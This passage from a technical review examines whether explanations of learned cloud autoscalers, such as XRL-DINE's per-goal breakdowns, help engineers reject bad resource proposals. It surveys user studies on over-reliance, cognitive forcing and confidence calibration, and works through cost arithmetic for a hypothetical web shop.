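| Revenue | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cost | −4.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 | +0.3 | +2.3 |

The autoscaler keeps the current number, with a total of 4.3. To show how much each goal contributed to the choice, XRL-DINE subtracts the value of that goal's worst action. For "keep", this gives 2.8 for satisfaction, 0.5 for revenue and 1.0 for cost. A chart of these figures would show satisfaction as by far the largest contribution, and an engineer might conclude that the autoscaler was protecting shoppers.

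But cost was the reason the autoscaler didn't add a server. Adding one was better for satisfaction by 0.2 and for revenue by 0.5, while keeping the current number was better for cost by 1.0. Without cost, adding a server would have won by 8.0 to 7.3. Satisfaction therefore explains why the autoscaler didn't remove a server, but not why it didn't add one. An explanation should compare the chosen action with the one the engineer has in mind, which during a surge is usually adding capacity.

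Feit and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied XRL-DINE to a simulated web application with recorded traffic. As requests increased, the system reduced optional page content instead of adding servers, although its revenue component repeatedly favoured adding them. At one point satisfaction contributed most to the decision to change nothing, but the system would have added a server without the much smaller influence of cost. A developer who disagreed with that trade-off could change the goals' weights and retrain the system.

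These explanations are faithful in that they show the figures the system added up to make its choice, but they do not explain how it arrived at each figure. If it has learned that a server is worth 5.0 for satisfaction when the true value is 9.0, XRL-DINE will report 5.0. Delays can also make the figures hard to interpret. A new server takes time to start, while cutting optional content helps at once, so the system may favour the cut because it works sooner, a reason the chart does not show.

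XRL-DINE works only with systems that calculate a value for each action, and many learned systems choose actions in other ways. CrystalBox avoids this restriction by training a separate program to predict the future reward for each goal, without changing the original system. In the video example, it showed that high quality would probably have caused the picture to freeze in one situation but not in the other, which attribution had failed to reveal. Its predictions took under 10 milliseconds. The original system may never have calculated such predictions, in which case they don't explain what caused its decision, but they can still help in judging that decision by forecasting each action's consequences.

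Nobody can read an explanation of every decision, so XRL-DINE also selects which decisions to highlight. It flags a decision when one goal strongly favoured a different action, and developers can adjust how strong that preference must be. In tests covering 62,000 time steps, adjusting this threshold could vary the share of flagged decisions from almost none to all. The flags would alert an engineer to trade-offs between cost and satisfaction, but they could miss an error that affects every goal alike. If a learned system had received the false reading of zero usage that misled Google's quota system, every goal might have favoured cutting capacity or been neutral, so XRL-DINE would have found no disagreement to flag.

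## Do explanations help engineers understand an autoscaler, or only feel surer?

Engineers who use XRL-DINE, the tool that breaks a learned system's decisions down by goal, can answer most questions about what the system did. No published study appears to have shown that they also get better at overruling the system. The closest evidence comes from two versions of *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* by Metzger, Laufer and colleagues. For the 2023 version, they tested 54 people, all of whom had the tool. For the 2024 version, they tested 73, gave the tool to only some of them, and asked participants how confident they were in their answers.

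### Questions about a simulated web application

Metzger and colleagues used the simulated web application that Feit and colleagues had used to try out XRL-DINE. Its learned autoscaler could add or remove a server, or change the share of requests that received optional, compute-heavy content such as recommendations. Participants read an introduction, opened an interactive dashboard that covered 21 time steps, and answered eight multiple-choice questions. The researchers did not show them the reward formula, so participants had to work out the autoscaler's goals from the dashboard.

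| What the questions asked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Why the application was in its current state | 80% |
| Why the autoscaler chose one action over another, and how clear-cut the choice was | 72% |
| Which goals the autoscaler was pursuing | 77% |

Participants answered 76% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 21% for random guessing. A third of them got all eight right. Two questions about why the autoscaler had chosen one action over another were among the hardest, with 61% and 63% of answers correct. Engineers in Klinaku and colleagues' workshop wanted answers to similar questions, so the tool helped least with what engineers probably most need to understand.

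The participants gave about 0.67 correct answers a minute, or one every 90 seconds. (The paper mistakenly turns this into two-thirds of a minute per correct answer.)

Only about six of the 54 participants worked in industry, while 82% were students or researchers. Participants also did not have to know about cloud computing. Metzger and colleagues found no significant difference between job groups, but with so few people from industry, they could have detected only a very large one.

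The researchers also checked whether participants had understood the introduction. Only 22 of the 54 answered all the check questions correctly, and they scored 82% on the main questions. The other 32 must have averaged about 71%. People who had misunderstood part of the introduction could still find many of the answers on the dashboard, which suggests some questions tested chart reading more than knowledge of how the autoscaler worked.

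After the eight questions, participants rated the tool. Of their answers about its usefulness, 64% were positive and 15% negative. For ease of use, 53% were positive and 28% negative. The most popular statement was that the dashboard would make their job easier, although operating an autoscaler was not the job of most participants. The researchers did not ask how sure participants were of their answers to the eight questions, so the 2023 version cannot show whether the tool made anyone overconfident.

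### The missing control group

Metzger and colleagues compared participants who used XRL-DINE with random guessing, rather than with a control group that lacked it. They argued that nobody can understand a neural network's decisions unaided, so a control group could only guess, and the comparison would reflect only the unfairness of the test.

This argument depends on people without the tool doing no better than chance, which was not tested with a control group. They might rule out implausible answers or use what they know about web applications. If they scored 50%, the tool's benefit would be 26 percentage points, not 55. Engineers at work also don't have to guess at random, because ordinary monitoring shows them traffic, response times and the number of servers.

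XRL-DINE's dashboard includes some of this ordinary information, such as the traffic and the actions the autoscaler took. To find out what the explanations add, researchers would have to show those charts to all participants and the breakdown by goal to only half the participants.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

The journal version of *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, published in September 2024, describes a study that split 73 software engineers into a group with XRL-DINE and a control group without it. The study recorded their answers and how confident they were of being right. The abstract lists these measures but gives no results, so it doesn't show whether confidence rose with accuracy, or how sure participants were when they were wrong.

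Group averages alone could not show whether explanations improve engineers' understanding or only their confidence. In the invented figures below, both groups with the tool have the same accuracy and the same average confidence, but the tool has affected them very differently.

| Group | Correct answers | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 40% | 44% | 47% | 42% |
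| With the tool, errors unnoticed | 75% | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| With the tool, errors suspected | 75% | 78% | 88% | 48% |

Engineers who use the tool and don't suspect their errors understand more on average than people without it. But they are nearly as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, and much surer of their wrong answers than people without the tool. This makes their remaining mistakes more dangerous, because they don't know when to look again before they act.

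Research outside the cloud gives some reason to expect that engineers will misunderstand an autoscaler without noticing, even when it is explained to them. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of explaining a program that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Participants did better than random guessing with only one of them and were generally overconfident. How well they felt they understood an explanation did not predict their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised confidence while accuracy stayed at about 49%. XRL-DINE may do better, since its users in 2023 were far more accurate than chance.

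### Understanding a decision and overruling it

The 2023 version measured understanding rather than reliance, because participants answered questions about decisions the autoscaler had already made. They could not accept or override those decisions, and nobody asked them whether any were wrong.

An engineer could correctly identify the goals that led the autoscaler to cut optional content instead of adding servers and still not know whether to overrule it. For the web shop, the right choice would depend on how much it sells through its product recommendations, which the dashboard does not show. An engineer who knows about tomorrow's sale, however, can rightly overrule the autoscaler without understanding how it weighs its goals.

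The researchers also took their scenario from a period after the autoscaler's learning had settled, and they tested only one system. Good scores in those conditions are weak evidence of how engineers would handle a false usage reading or a fault the autoscaler does not measure.

### Other studies with engineers

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an AI system recommended code changes to software engineers. The engineers reported more trust as the explanations became fuller, but the fullest explanations also led them to reject more recommendations. A platform team that surveyed only trust would therefore have misread how its engineers acted on the recommendations.

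It is unclear whether those extra rejections were justified. The researchers checked the recommendations by hand to keep their quality constant and left the effect of varying accuracy to future work. If all the recommendations were sound, the fullest explanations increased under-reliance. The experiment cannot show whether the same explanations would have helped engineers catch bad advice.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) comes closer in method. Participants judged simulated attacks on drones. The researchers recorded their decisions before and after they saw the system's interface, then calculated Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A study of resizing proposals could use the same procedure, but the drone results would not apply directly, because a missed attack and an undersized server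 have different warning signs and consequences.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2026) covers 17 weeks at AWS in which human operators and an AI agent worked on 232 production incidents using runbooks, which are written instructions for diagnosing and fixing known problems. This setting is far more realistic than a simulated web application, but the study examined how to build an agent into incident response rather than whether an explanation helps an operator reject a wrong allocation.

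Practitioners in the survey *What Should I Do?* (2026) wanted a readable plan of every infrastructure change that AI proposes, and explanations before AI changes anything in production. Support was at least 89% for the plan and 96% for the explanations on both of the survey's measures. One participant warned that "it's dangerous to blindly trust what it says". A plan would show the shop's owner that memory is about to fall from 2 gigabytes to 1.4, which helps catch an obvious mistake, but it would not show whether 1.4 is enough. The survey also measured only what people want, and a feature can sound useful but make little difference, as Adobe's unused slider did.

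None of these studies separately measures how often engineers accept correct resource allocations and how often they accept wrong ones, and no other published test appears to do so. Researchers have put far more effort into building explanations than into testing them on people. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and found that most approaches to self-explaining systems were still conceptual, with no standard way to evaluate them. Tests of working tools, including the one by Gajcin and colleagues, often have no human participants.

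### An experiment that would measure reliance

The missing experiment needs a set of resizing proposals whose consequences the researchers already know. They could learn these by replaying recorded traffic on a test cluster, once under an application's current limit and once under the proposed one. In production, they would see only one of the two outcomes. *ScaleBench* (2026), a platform for repeatable tests of autoscalers on Kubernetes, could provide some of the software. It mainly tests changes to the number of copies of an application, so researchers might have to extend it to test memory and processor limits.

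Suppose each engineer judges 40 proposed cuts, 30 sound and 10 unsound. In five of the unsound cases, the explanation contains a clue, such as a forecast based on two quiet weeks before a sale. In the other five, the recommender does not measure what makes the cut unsound, as with the sidecar in GitHub's outage, but a separate chart shows it. If explanations improve judgment, engineers who see them should refuse more of the cuts with a clue than engineers who don't. If explanations mainly reassure, the engineers who see them will accept more of the unsound cuts without a clue.

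The researchers would randomly assign working engineers to three groups and give everyone the same usage charts and calendar of events. The first group would see only the proposals. The second would also see faithful explanations. The third would see the proposals with fluent but empty text of the same length as the explanations, such as "the recommender analysed recent usage and selected an efficient limit". If the empty text raised acceptance as much as the faithful explanations did, the content of the explanations was probably not what persuaded people.

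Each engineer would write down a limit before seeing the proposal, then accept or refuse the proposal and estimate the chance that it is safe. The researchers could calculate both measures of reliance from the limits and decisions, and use the estimates to check whether engineers were less confident in their wrong decisions than in their right ones.

The replays would also show how much money an accepted cut saves and for how many minutes the application misses its service-level objective. Researchers should report those minutes separately as well as converting them into money, because the cost per minute differs between companies.

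At the prices given earlier for the shop, a sound cut saves $200 and an unsound one loses $20,000. Suppose that engineers without explanations accept 60% of both sound and unsound cuts, while those with explanations accept 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. If 3% of proposals in production are unsound, this large improvement in judgment would reduce the average loss per hundred proposals from $24,360 to $2,480. An owner who refused every proposal would still do better, losing nothing. Engineers who accept 80% of sound cuts would have to accept fewer than 26% of unsound ones to do better than that owner.

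Such an experiment does not need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the acceptance of unsound cuts, researchers would need about 97 judgments of unsound cuts in each group. Ten engineers per group would be enough if every judgment were independent. But one person's answers tend to be similar, and with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, researchers would need about 19 engineers per group, or 57 across three groups. Metzger and colleagues recruited 73 participants for their 2024 version.

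The main weakness is that one in four proposals is unsound, far more than most engineers would meet at work, and people who keep finding errors will probably stay more alert. At a more realistic 3%, each engineer would see about one unsound proposal among the 40, and each group would need at least 80 people. If a trial used live proposals and they arrived as often as the incidents at AWS, about 14 a week, it would take around nine years to collect enough unsound ones to compare just two groups.

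## What do experiments on other kinds of decisions show about explanations and reliance?

The closest evidence on whether explanations help engineers reject bad resource allocations comes from experiments in which people made decisions about reviews, meals, mazes and skin lesions. Most participants were paid to take part online. In several large experiments, explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. In others, explanations helped people catch mistakes. Researchers disagree about why explanations don't always help. Some think people avoid the effort of reading them closely. Others think most explanations are about as hard to check as the original problem, so checking them isn't worth the effort.

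### An AI no better than its users

In the early experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made them accept more advice would have improved their results (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*). In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with explained advice. The program alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done even better by always following it.

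Bansal and colleagues therefore tested an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people online, and those who passed a screening test either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation and stated confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short argument for the logic questions. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

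The AI's advice made people more accurate, but explanations added no measurable improvement. People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that most influenced the AI. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

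Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, participants who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes were obvious. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants therefore learned to rely on it less, but this is tentative because they proposed it after seeing the results.

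The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves. Application owners have an easier task when they doubt a proposed cut, because they can refuse it and keep a limit that already works.

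### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people seldom analyse each explanation. Instead they form a general impression of the AI's competence, and the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression. The researchers tested cognitive forcing, a remedy from medicine that interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they have to think. For example, a doctor may have to complete a checklist before settling on a diagnosis.

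In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, tried to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, clicked to see it, or made their own choice first and could then revise it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

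| Result | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because participants also became more sceptical of good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, correct answers fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain. At the web shop's prices, where a bad cut loses a hundred times what a good one saves, forcing would still be worthwhile.

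Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also reported trusting these designs and wanting to use them slightly less, though both differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A platform team that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore pick the one that leads operators to accept more of the system's mistakes.

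Forcing also helped participants who enjoy mental effort more than it helped the rest. Among those who enjoy it, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, though that increase may be due to chance.

An application owner who receives a few proposals a month could easily write down a limit before seeing the recommended one. This is less practical for a platform engineer responsible for two thousand applications, because even a 30-second wait for each would add up to about 17 hours. During an outage, an enforced delay could do more harm than the mistake it prevents.

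### Making the answer cheaper to check

People may have good reason to avoid the effort of checking an AI's advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh that effort against what they gain by being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage could read either the AI's argument or the passage itself. If an explanation makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone, people should check more often and catch more mistakes.

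The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. In some versions, participants also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Participants received feedback during practice but not in the main test.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on acceptance of wrong exits |
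|---|---|
| Drew the route on a small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Drew the route on a large maze | Fell |
| Wrote the route as a list of directions | No clear change |
| Coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero, in a group of 15 people |
| Paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent | Fell |

Small mazes are so easy that a drawn route saves little work. On a large maze, following a line is much quicker than searching for the exit. A list such as "left, up, right, up" gives the same route, but the reader has to trace it step by step. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer was worth more, which is evidence against the idea that over-reliance is a fixed habit.

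This account also fits cognitive forcing. Once people have made their own choice, accepting the AI's suggestion no longer saves them the work of choosing, so they have less reason to accept it blindly. The account fits the book reviews too, where people could spot the AI's mistakes with little effort.

The maze experiments were unusually favourable to explanations, however, because the researchers gave every wrong suggestion a visible flaw. Easy checking prevents over-reliance only if the check can reveal the mistake. An explanation for an unsound cut may contain no flaw if, as in GitHub's outage, the problem lies in something the system does not measure.

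### Persuasive reasons and misleading clarity

Newer experiments include explanations that are easy to read but hard to verify. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 online participants to predict whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Three-quarters also saw a written explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

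The explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy, but they increased reliance on the model's predictions, whether those predictions were right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The cost-of-verification account predicts a result like this, because the facts in the explanations were already in the table, and readers could check those facts, such as a student studying ten hours a week, but not whether the student would pass.

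Readers are also poor judges of which explanations help them. In their Ms. Pac-Man experiment, Towers and colleagues asked 100 people which of four goals a trained program was pursuing, so random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the program did in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
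| Forecast of its future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced it | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers with the description were little better than guesses. Towers and colleagues also found that very confident answers were right only 21% of the time with the description, compared with 60% with the video.

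The forecast of rewards worked well for only one goal, losing a life as quickly as possible, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. Only that goal produced negative rewards, so participants could recognize it from the sign alone. For the other goals, they had to compare the size and frequency of rewards, and they did little better than chance. Like Metzger and colleagues' work on autoscalers, this experiment tested understanding, not reliance, but it suggests that an explanation works best when readers can quickly find the fact they need.

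Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find similar results for accuracy. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) found that AI support with explanations improved people's performance on classification tasks, but that the explanations were not the main reason. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a larger meta-analysis, with 4,589 participants, and begins from the same conflict in the literature, where some studies report gains and others report negligible or negative effects. Both papers concern performance, which can improve just because people accept more advice from a system that is usually right, as Schoeffer and colleagues' formula shows. Pooled accuracy therefore cannot show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

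### Explaining the whole model and its limits

An explanation can also describe how a model behaves in general, which might help a platform team decide which recommender to adopt. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested this with 196 online participants, who rated programs that recognise handwritten digits. All participants first compared two programs using only accuracy figures. One scored 99% on one test but 80% on another, which suggested it had memorised its examples. The other scored 95% and 90%, and participants rightly trusted it more.

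About half the participants then compared another pair of programs using a map of the entire dataset, shown beside individual examples. The map marked the images where each program was uncertain or easy to fool. Participants again trusted the better program more. But those who saw the map were no more satisfied with their explanation, and trusted it no more, than those who saw only accuracy figures.

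Of the 85 people who said how they had used the map, 36 had looked at how many points were uncertain and 29 had checked whether the labels on individual images made sense. People could check the examples by eye, because uncertainty is reasonable for an untidy digit but suggests a problem with the program when the digit is neatly written. Because the experiment recorded only ratings, it shows that people can tell a better model from a worse one with a map or with two percentages, but not that they can tell which of a model's answers to reject.

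In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) examined judgments of individual cases. They showed 418 people in Britain 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's cancer score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants first received one of five introductions. The fullest warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's answer.

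Examples of confident or uncertain predictions made little difference to how closely people's trust matched the AI's real performance. The warning had some effect compared with an introduction without examples. The researchers compared participants' judgments with six indicators of performance, and the difference was significant for three when participants rated their trust and for four when they estimated accuracy, but it did not appear in a general trust questionnaire.

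The particular cases people saw seemed to matter much more than the introduction. They accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's actual performance, while the introduction accounted for about 3%. But part of the 31% arises from how the gap is calculated. If everyone had rated their trust at 70% regardless of what they saw, the gap would still have been larger for those who happened to see a bad set of predictions. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

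Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants did not learn which lesions were cancerous and could not check the AI's answers themselves. The study measured what participants believed but did not ask them to accept or reject a diagnosis, so it does not show how they would have acted.

### Data scientists and automated machine learning

The closest experiment with technically trained people concerns software that builds predictive models automatically. For *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) recruited 20 students with machine learning experience, most of them postgraduates. Like application owners, the students had to decide whether to deploy something that an automated system had produced.

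Each student reviewed two packets of screenshots about models for approving loans. Both packets included standard performance figures, and one also had either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software had constructed new variables from it. With the extra material, average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5, and self-rated understanding from 3.6 to 4.0. The number of students willing to deploy one of the models rose from 3 of 20 to 16 of 20.

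At least 13 students were therefore willing to deploy a model with the extra material but not without it. Drozdal and colleagues did not establish whether any of the models was good enough to approve loans, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the extra material improved the students' judgment or made them overconfident.

The students also ranked 27 kinds of information by importance for trust. Performance figures came first, while knowing how the software had constructed new variables came 25th. Yet nine of the ten students who saw the diagram of that process were willing to deploy a model, compared with seven of the ten who saw charts of the input data, which the students ranked much higher. The groups are too small to show that the diagram was more persuasive, but the ranking suggests that an explanation can accompany a large change in willingness to act even if people consider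 its content unimportant.

### Two resizing proposals

Taken together, the results so far suggest that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking an answer easier than solving the problem alone. Suppose the web shop's owner receives two proposals.

The first recommendation is to lower each copy's memory limit from 2 gigabytes to 1.5, because no copy has used more than 1.2 gigabytes in the past 90 days, which included three sales. The owner can check this by comparing the peaks on the usage chart for the sale days with the proposed limit. This takes a few minutes, much less than working out a suitable limit from scratch. If the recommender missed a sale because some data had not arrived, the chart might show a peak of 1.7 gigabytes, an error as easy to see as a maze route that goes through a wall. The owner can't tell from the chart whether the next sale will be busier, but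 can catch many of the errors that would make the cut unsafe.

The second proposal is to reduce the processor limit next week, because the recommender forecasts 30% less traffic. Its explanation cites two quiet weeks and a similar fall last year. The owner can confirm both, but neither shows whether traffic will fall next week. To check that, the owner would have to forecast the traffic independently. The explanation may still make the proposal more convincing, as the written explanations did for Marusich and colleagues' participants.

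A small calculation shows how much this difference matters. As before, p is the probability that a cut is sound, S the saving if it is and L the loss if it is not. Let c be the cost of the owner's time and d the share of unsound cuts that the check reveals. If the owner accepts every proposal that passes, and the check never rejects a sound one, then

average result per proposal = p × S − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L − c

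The table uses the shop's earlier figures, in which 97% of cuts are sound, a sound cut saves $200, and an unsound cut loses $20,000. The values for time and detection are invented.

| What the owner does | Cost of time | Unsound cuts caught | Average result per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | $0 | 100% | $0 |
| Accepts everything | $0 | 0% | −$406 |
| Works out each limit from scratch | $150 | 95% | $14 |
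| Checks the claim against a usage chart | $25 | 90% | $109 |
| Reads the reasons behind a forecast | $25 | 20% | −$311 |

Checking against the chart gives the best result because it catches nearly as many errors as working from scratch, at a sixth of the cost. Reading the forecast's reasons is as quick as checking the chart but misses most errors, and an owner who reads them and accepts whatever sounds plausible does worse than one who refuses every cut. At these prices, a $25 check has to catch about 72% of unsound cuts to be better than refusing every cut.

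Designers could make part of the forecast easier to check by listing the events it took into account. An owner who sees that a sale planned for Friday is missing can reject the proposal in seconds. The owner could also leave the limit unchanged for a week and compare the forecast with actual traffic, but would lose a week's savings. Neither approach would reveal a surge that nobody had planned.

### How far the results apply to cloud operators

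Most of these participants had no special knowledge of the task. *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 study of tutoring decisions, cites evidence that non-experts are more prone to over-reliance because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. An experienced engineer can read a usage chart quickly and may know about a sale that isn't in the recommender's data. But expertise also makes it easier to solve the problem without help, so an explanation may save an expert little work, just as the drawn route saved people little work on a small maze. Experts also take mental shortcuts, and Buçinca and colleagues note that these can lead to diagnostic errors in medicine.

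Operators also use the same system for months or years, whereas most of these experiments lasted about 15 to 35 minutes. In that time, an engineer could learn that a recommender handles steady traffic well but sales events badly. The engineer could just as easily stop reading explanations after the first hundred were fine. In the experiments, typically 16% to 35% of the advice was wrong, so participants saw mistakes regularly. If only 3% of proposals are unsound, an engineer who checks 100 of them will find about three bad ones, and the other 97 checks will seem wasted.

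Feedback also arrives more slowly in the cloud. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned at once whether they had been right, which may be why those judging book reviews came to rely on the AI less. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after every decision, but explanations still increased reliance on wrong predictions. An owner may wait weeks for a busy day to test a recommended cut they accepted, and may never find out whether one they refused was safe. Experiments with immediate feedback therefore probably overstate how quickly operators would learn when to reject a recommendation.

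High stakes could make operators more careful. If raising a bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, the threat of a $20,000 outage should give an owner a strong reason to open the usage chart. But more care helps little when the owner can't check what matters, such as next week's traffic. The maze experiments also mainly measured how often people accepted wrong advice, and a frightened owner can reduce that rate to zero by refusing every cut, including the safe ones.

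## Do stated confidence, limits and rollback work better than explanations?

Minimum and maximum sizes, gradual changes and automatic rollback have a stronger case than explanations because they limit the damage from a bad proposal even when nobody spots the mistake. That case rests mainly on arithmetic and companies' experience, since no published experiment appears to have compared these safeguards with explanations. Researchers have tested two approaches that aim to improve the operator's judgment instead. The system either states how sure it is or prompts people who seem to trust it too much or too little.

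### What a stated 90% should mean

A recommender's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the recommender is right. For every confidence level p,

share of proposals that prove safe, among those marked p = p

To check this, a team can group past proposals by stated confidence and count how many in each group proved safe. Suppose the web shop's platform team has replayed 100 resizing proposals on a test cluster and knows how each turned out.

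| Stated chance of being safe | Proposals | Proved safe | Actual share | Overconfident by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | −5 points |

The gap in the first row is probably real, because a recommender that was truly right 90% of the time would do this badly in only about one in 40 samples of 50 proposals. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average size of the gaps, weighted by the number of proposals in each row. Here it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points. The team could correct the scores by displaying 80% wherever the recommender reports 90%, which works as long as future proposals resemble past ones.

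Much smaller errors matter at the shop's prices, where a cut is worth accepting only if its probability of being safe is above 0.990. Suppose the recommender marks a group of cuts 99.5% safe, but only 98% of them are. An owner who believes the figure expects to gain $99 per cut but loses $204 on average, even though a calibration error of 1.5 points would look excellent in a report.

Calibrated scores can also be useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which answers are right. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed cuts, the recommender was right 97% of the time, so marking every cut 97% safe would be calibrated, but the owner would refuse them all. Marking the 950 cuts with steady traffic 99.5% safe and the 50 before a sale 50% safe would also be calibrated, and an owner who followed those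 scores would accept the 950 and gain $89,000.

### Better-matched reliance without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers were right 65% of the time alone, and the model that advised them was right 75%. Some workers also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. They followed the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the other workers followed it about equally at every confidence level.

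The scores therefore helped people rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make the final predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was low, the workers' own guesses were on average even less accurate than the model's, so relying on them instead did not help.

Application owners would gain more from such doubts because they can keep the current limit. Knowing something that the recommender does not, such as the date of a sale, could also help them. Some of the workers knew one fact that their model lacked, marital status. This made no clear difference, but the model was nearly as accurate without that fact.

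A second experiment replaced the confidence score with a chart of how each fact had influenced the model. The nine workers did not rely on the model more when its confidence was higher. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that scores work better than explanations.

### Confidence in security alerts

Security analysts face a similar choice when they decide whether to investigate an alert or close it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, compared three ways of displaying an alert, but they tested no people. They ran two attack-detection programs on recorded network traffic and used a fixed rule in place of the analyst. The results for one program were:

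| Display | Rule in place of the analyst | Attacks missed | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Investigate at 50% or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Uncorrected confidence | Investigate at 70% or more | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Calibrated confidence and a recommendation | Investigate at 9% or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

The researchers weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold for investigating alerts of 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9%. The third display reduced the weighted error total by 83% compared with the first. But the researchers changed the threshold and the calibration together, and the lower threshold could account for most of the gain. The third display also labelled alerts with scores between 45% and 55% as uncertain so that analysts would investigate them, but this could not have helped because those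 scores were already above the threshold.

Only an experiment with people could show whether real analysts who see uncorrected confidence wait for it to reach 70%, and Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned one with 40 participants. Their simulation does support showing a score next to the threshold calculated from the costs. The shop's owner could make better use of "97% safe" if the display also showed that, at the shop's prices, a cut needs a score of 99%.

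### Confidence in cloud incident diagnosis

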